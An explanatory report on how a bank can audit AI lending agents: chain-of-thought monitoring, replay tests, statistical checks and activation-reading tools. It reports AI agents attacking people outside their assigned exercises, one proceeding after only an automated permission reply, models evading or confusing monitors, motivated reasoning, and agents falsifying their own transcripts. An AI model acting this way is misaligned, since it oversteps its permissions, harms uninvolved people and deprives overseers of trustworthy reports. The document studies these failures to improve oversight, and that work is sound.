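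Their second study planted an expert's opinion, as in Young's test. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases, 11 in which the opinion had changed the model's answer and 11 in which it hadn't. But the monitor also had access to the right answer, and checking whether the model had given it would have worked equally well without the chain of thought. The perfect score therefore did not show that the chains of thought were faithful, even though 73% of them mentioned the expert. Attempts to trace the opinion's influence inside the model failed.

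Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about chains of thought should state which property they mean, which text they examined and which steps in their argument they only assumed. A bank could apply this to its own reports. "We monitor the agent's reasoning" might mean that the bank stores the text, that a program reads it, or that the program has caught a known share of planted violations, and only the last is evidence that the monitoring works.

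### How monitorable are current models?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a language model rate chains of thought on legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they contained everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models of the time scored high on difficult tasks. However, these ratings compare the text with the answer, so a convincing invented argument can also score well.

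OpenAI uses a different method, developed by Guan and colleagues. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint affected its answer, which steps it took, or whether it cheated. The score is essentially the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

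In these tests, monitors that can read chains of thought do substantially better than those that see only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed for longer chains of thought, though it remained in a few tests.

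In tests with programming tasks that had no honest solution, Sol usually described its workaround as a way to bypass the rules, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but it makes the text harder for a monitor to judge.

Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion works mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. Training can also make chains of thought less informative.

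OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model behaved better in its other tests. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. If the monitor in that simulation relied partly on chains of thought, some of this drop could reflect poorer detection. OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps declining at this rate, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misconduct.

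### Why read chains of thought at all?

The best argument for reading the logged reasoning is that a model often needs written steps to solve a hard problem. If it can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate results, at least some of what it writes must affect the answer. Puduppully and colleagues' results fit this argument. The model that could write out valid steps solved 98.8% of the problems with 15 operations, about four times as many as the one that had to answer immediately.

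The argument is weaker for easy tasks, and more tasks are easy for stronger models. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks Astra can do this way may be about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. An ordinary loan decision involves comparing a few figures with a few limits, so a strong model may not need to write anything down to make it. The model could then make the decision before writing its chain of thought. Logged reasoning is more likely to be useful for a long fraud investigation with dozens of linked steps.

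Chains of thought have also exposed misconduct that a list of actions would not fully explain. OpenAI already uses them to find cheating by its models during training and by agents it uses internally. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Its chains of thought showed that it had considered the limits of its task beforehand, which its actions alone did not show. In some cases, it had asked for permission, received only an automated reply, recognised it as automated and gone ahead. Similar evidence would help an auditor of a loan agent distinguish a misunderstanding of the approval rule from a knowing breach.

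According to Puduppully and colleagues, the evaluator METR recently investigated a large group of agents by reading their raw chains of thought. METR reported that the agents had coordinated their work, recruited one another for risky experiments and, in one case, considered sacrificing an agent's own success for the group. Puduppully and colleagues caution that this method assumes the text is at least a reliable guide to how the agents reached their decisions.

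Chains of thought are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an agent writes that it will skip the income check and then skips it, the text has helped the bank find a real violation, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its decision. But if the text mentions nothing suspicious, the bank can't conclude that nothing suspicious influenced the decision.

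### What can a customer actually log?

Many organisations that use agents never see the full chain of thought. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Level | What the bank can store |
|---|---|
| Internal computation | The numbers inside the network while it works |
| Raw reasoning | The complete chain of thought |
| Processed reasoning | A summary or filtered version from the provider |
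| Explanation for users | The reasons in the final answer |

If the bank runs the model itself, it can store the raw text of its reasoning. In principle it can also store the internal computation, which some newer monitoring tools can partly read. Some providers of hosted models return only a summary of the reasoning, and even professional evaluators may get no more than that. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, could read Astra's chains of thought for two days but had no access to those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

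A summary can lose information that an auditor needs. Li and colleagues point out that it may omit doubts and changes of mind and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If the loan agent wrote, "The payslip may be forged, but the manager wants this approved," a summary might read, "The agent reviewed the payslip and approved the loan." Li and colleagues did not measure how often summaries distort the reasoning, so a bank can't assume that this is rare.

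Final answers can leave out even more. In Young's rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of chains of thought and no final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined almost the same cases one by one and found a mismatch between the chain of thought and the final answer in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

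A model may have good reason to leave its reasoning out of a short answer, so a mismatch between the two is not necessarily deception. Whatever the cause, a log that stores only the answer loses the same information. If the bank had used Step-3.5-Flash and stored only its answers, it would have lost nearly every acknowledgement that the full text contained.

The decision record should therefore state which kind of text it holds and whether the provider shortened it. An auditor learns a little about the decision if a complete chain of thought doesn't mention the manager's note, but a summary may lack the note only because the provider left it out. Like the output of an explanation tool, this text should have its own field, separate from the rules that software evaluated.

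When choosing a provider, the bank should ask whether it can get the raw text for a disputed case, how long the provider keeps the text and who decides whether to release it. If the provider deletes the text after a month and the borrower stops paying a year later, the summary in the bank's log will be the only remaining account of the reasoning.

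## What can be checked when the reasoning cannot be read?

Even if the bank has only a summary of its agent's reasoning, or a score with no reasoning, it can investigate a decision. It can check whether the system had permission to make the decision, run the case again with one fact changed, or look for patterns across thousands of cases. It can also switch to a model that people can read, or use new tools that translate a network's internal activity into text.

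### Was the system allowed to do this?

An auditor can answer these questions about the 12,000-euro loan without knowing how version 3.2 arrived at 0.18.

| Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Had the bank approved version 3.2 for this kind of loan? | Registry | Yes, for personal loans up to 25,000 euros |
| Was that version live on 3 March 2026? | Registry | Yes |
| Did the rules allow an automatic refusal? | Decision log | No, the income data were 120 days old |
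| Could caseworker 0383 approve this amount? | Staff permissions | Yes, up to 20,000 euros |
| Did the bank pay out exactly what the caseworker approved? | Hash of the payment order | Yes |

Solozobov likewise limits the Decision Event Schema to authorisation when a machine learning model decides on its own. For fixed rules, and for models combined with rules, Solozobov expects the schema to allow a full reconstruction of what caused the decision. That expects too much for the combined systems, since the proposal to refuse the loan came from a score nobody can explain.

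Like a rule check, this kind of review doesn't depend on anything the model writes. A bad argument can mislead a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed its model's misconduct, because the model's faulty reasoning justified what it did. A program that compares each target with a list of permitted ones would not have read that reasoning.

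This approach does not assess whether the decision was good. Solozobov notes that the records of Faramesh, the system that authorises agents' actions, can prove that an action had permission when it ran, but not that the intention behind it was correct. Every answer in the table would be the same if version 3.2 had marked the applicant down for living in a poor district.

The check also relies on the organisation to report honestly which model it is running. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting AI models in use, and found that 15 depend on technology that commercial providers already run. But Ansari considers them ready only where the organisation running the model cooperates, because a dishonest one could misstate which model is answering. If the bank's server reported the hash of version 3.2 while running a different model, the auditor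 would check the permissions of the wrong model.

### Replaying the loan with one input changed

The log does not show whether the old income figure caused the proposed refusal. To find out, the auditor loads version 3.2, confirms that the stored inputs still give 0.18, and then changes one input at a time.

| Change | Default probability | Proposed result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | Refuse |
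| Income of 2,900 euros a month instead of 2,400 | 0.13 | Approve |
| Debts of 5,000 euros instead of 9,000 | 0.14 | Approve |
| Five years in the job instead of one | 0.17 | Refuse |
| A different postcode | 0.18 | Refuse |

The payslip showed 2,900 euros, so with up-to-date data the model would have proposed an approval. The auditor now knows that the old figure changed the model's proposal, without knowing anything about its formula.

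Changing one input at a time can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose another applicant has both a missed payment and a court judgment, and either is enough to push the score over the limit. If the auditor replays the decision with only one of them removed, the result is the same. The auditor has to remove both at once to avoid concluding that neither mattered.

Some changes also create people who can't exist. If the auditor changes a 45-year-old applicant's age to 20 but leaves 22 years of employment in the file, the model's output means little because its training data contained no such case. Replays can also miss indirect discrimination. Changing an applicant's sex may not affect the score even if the model penalises part-time work, which is more common among women.

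An auditor testing an agent must run each version of the case many times, as OpenAI does in its tests with planted hints. Even if the bank runs the case 50 times with the branch manager's note and 50 times without it, an apparent effect of 30 percentage points could be off by about 19 points.

### Replaying an agent's misconduct

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". Taken at face value, its statements suggested that it had made an honest mistake in treating a real person as simulated.

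Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation by replaying the incident. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the history with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person. They either let Mythos 5 continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

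After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it carried out or prepared the attack in all 25 runs. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have made attacks rarer.

In a further edit, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This helps rule out the possibility that the model was ignoring the summary. The explicit ban had a large effect, whereas facts about the victim had no effect, but three attacks despite a ban are still alarming.

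When the researchers repeated their question after every turn of the replays, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. So it may have changed its answer by the time it attacked. But all 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was the circular argument that a legitimate exercise would never target a real outsider, so this person had to be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task.

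The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was invalid, but they have only indirect evidence because they lack access to the training. The gap between the models' answers and behaviour also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap. An auditor who questions an agent about a past decision should therefore ask in several ways.

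An agent may also detect that a replay isn't real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it so often suspected it was in a simulation. A scoring model can't detect a replay, so replays of the loan score don't have this problem.

Finally, investigators need the model and a trustworthy record of what it did. After another incident in July, in which agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR and Redwood Research could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) also quotes METR's finding that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A replay that starts from a falsified transcript tests a case that never happened, so an agent must not be able to edit its own log.

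### Testing thousands of decisions together

Some errors can be detected only across many decisions. Suppose a bank lends to 2,000 borrowers, and its model gives each a 10% chance of default. A single default doesn't show that the model is wrong, because about 200 are expected. But if 260 borrowers default, the model almost certainly underestimates the risk, because chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 27 either way.

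The same reasoning applies to differences between groups. Suppose the log contains 10,000 automatic decisions, half of them about women, and the bank refused 24% of the women and 20% of the men. If refusals had nothing to do with sex, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 samples of this size. Any single refusal could have many explanations, such as debts or a recent change of job. Over thousands of cases, the factors unrelated to sex roughly balance out between the groups, so a large gap must come from something related to sex. The bank refused 1,200 women, 200 more than it would have refused at the men's rate, but nobody can tell from the log which 200 women made up the difference.

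The next step is to find out what lies behind the gap.

| | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 1,000 of 2,500 (40%) | 750 of 1,875 (40%) |
| Higher income | 200 of 2,500 (8%) | 250 of 3,125 (8%) |
| All | 1,200 of 5,000 (24%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) |

Income accounts for the whole gap here, because the bank treated men and women in the same income band alike. Whether income justifies the gap is a legal question that the auditor can't settle from the log. If the rates had differed within each band, the auditor would need to look for another cause, such as the treatment of part-time work.

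Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a model sorts loan applicants into two classes, one with a 5% risk of default and one with a 30% risk, and these figures are accurate for everyone. The bank refuses the 30% class, which contains 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B. Of the applicants who would have repaid, the bank turns away 140 of 900 in group A (16%) and 350 of 825 in group B (42%). The model is equally accurate about risk in both groups, yet applicants who would have repaid are more than twice as likely to be turned away if they are in group B. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results and limit the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 comparisons would produce about five false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike.

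A log can also reveal drift, a gradual change in the applicants, the data or the model's accuracy. Lenders often compare current scores with those from the model's development using the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants the bank expected in score band i, and aᵢ is the actual share. If the bank expected 50%, 30% and 20% in its low, middle and high risk bands and now gets 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. With thousands of applicants, that change is far too large to be chance. The index also doesn't show whether the cause is a recession or a software fault that feeds the model monthly incomes as yearly ones.

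Scores are available at once, but defaults may take a year or more to appear, a problem Solozobov calls ground truth delay. To learn about the applicants it normally refuses, the bank could lend to a small random sample of people just above the limit and see how many repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults. The bank may also lack the data on sex or ethnicity needed to compare groups.

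Researchers can simulate situations in which agents might misbehave instead of waiting for rare real cases. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times for most models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, so the July attack was not a fluke. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, at most 8% for the other models, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's reasoning suggested that mainly practical obstacles held it back, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which could explain their low rates. A log of real decisions is better evidence on this point because it shows what the agent did when the consequences were real.

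### Using a model that people can read

The bank could avoid some of these difficulties by replacing version 3.2 with a scorecard. Cynthia Rudin argues that, for data such as income and debts, a carefully built simple model often predicts about as accurately as a complex one, contrary to the usual objection that simple models are less accurate.

The loan shows how a simple model can be made to match a complex one. A basic scorecard might start at 0.10, then add 0.04 for the applicant's low income and 0.02 for the high debts, for a total of 0.16. Version 3.2 gives 0.18 because it treats low income as a greater risk when debts are also high. If the developers add a line to the scorecard giving 0.02 for low income combined with high debts, the two models agree and anyone can see why. Developers can use the complex model to find such combinations, but the method stops working when the scorecard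 needs hundreds of extra lines, because nobody could then follow it.

If a simple model still performs worse than a complex one, the bank can estimate what the difference would cost. In Pratama and Tseng's test, the simple model rejected 530 more good applicants than the complex one and missed 109 more defaults. If the bank earns 500 euros on a good loan and loses 5,000 on a default, the simple model would cost it an extra 810,000 euros over about 6,500 applications, or 124 euros per application. Few banks would pay that much for a readable model. If better design cut the gap to a tenth, the cost would fall to about 12 euros per application, which might be less than the bank would otherwise spend on explanations and disputes.

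A scorecard can't replace the agent entirely, because it can't read a letter from an employer or chase a missing payslip. But the bank could have the agent collect the documents and the scorecard make the decision. The agent could still misread a payslip, but a caseworker can check a figure against a document far more easily than they can check a chain of thought.

### Translating a network's activity into text

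As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates them into ordinary language. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately.

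Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the result as the share of the variation in the activations that the second copy recovers:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still lose 20% to 40% of the variation. The training goal doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, which helps keep the descriptions readable.

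There is some evidence that the descriptions capture what a model is doing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the tool's description indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added them to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, and in under 3% with only other tools.

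The tool also picked up suspicions that Claude had not written down. Its descriptions contained signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, but in under 1% of the real conversations that Anthropic examined. One would expect the rate to be higher on the benchmark, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the percentages directly because nobody can observe what a model believes.

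The descriptions sometimes include made-up details. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can catch that by reading the original text, but a made-up claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The computation required is another obstacle, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing the activation at every token of a 2,000-token chain of thought would take 600,000 tokens. Simpler detectors may be more practical for routine monitoring. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than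 classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic already monitors its working systems using tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The update also announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason for Anthropic's urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly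 understood.

A bank that runs an open model itself can recompute the activations almost exactly by feeding the complete logged text back into the same model, so it doesn't have to store them. Anthropic has a tool that describes activations in words, and has released versions for several open models. Suppose the bank applies one to the loan agent, and the branch manager's note keeps appearing in the descriptions but never in the chain of thought. The bank can replay the case without the note to see whether the agent still approves the loan, but it shouldn't treat the descriptions alone as proof that the note influenced the decision.
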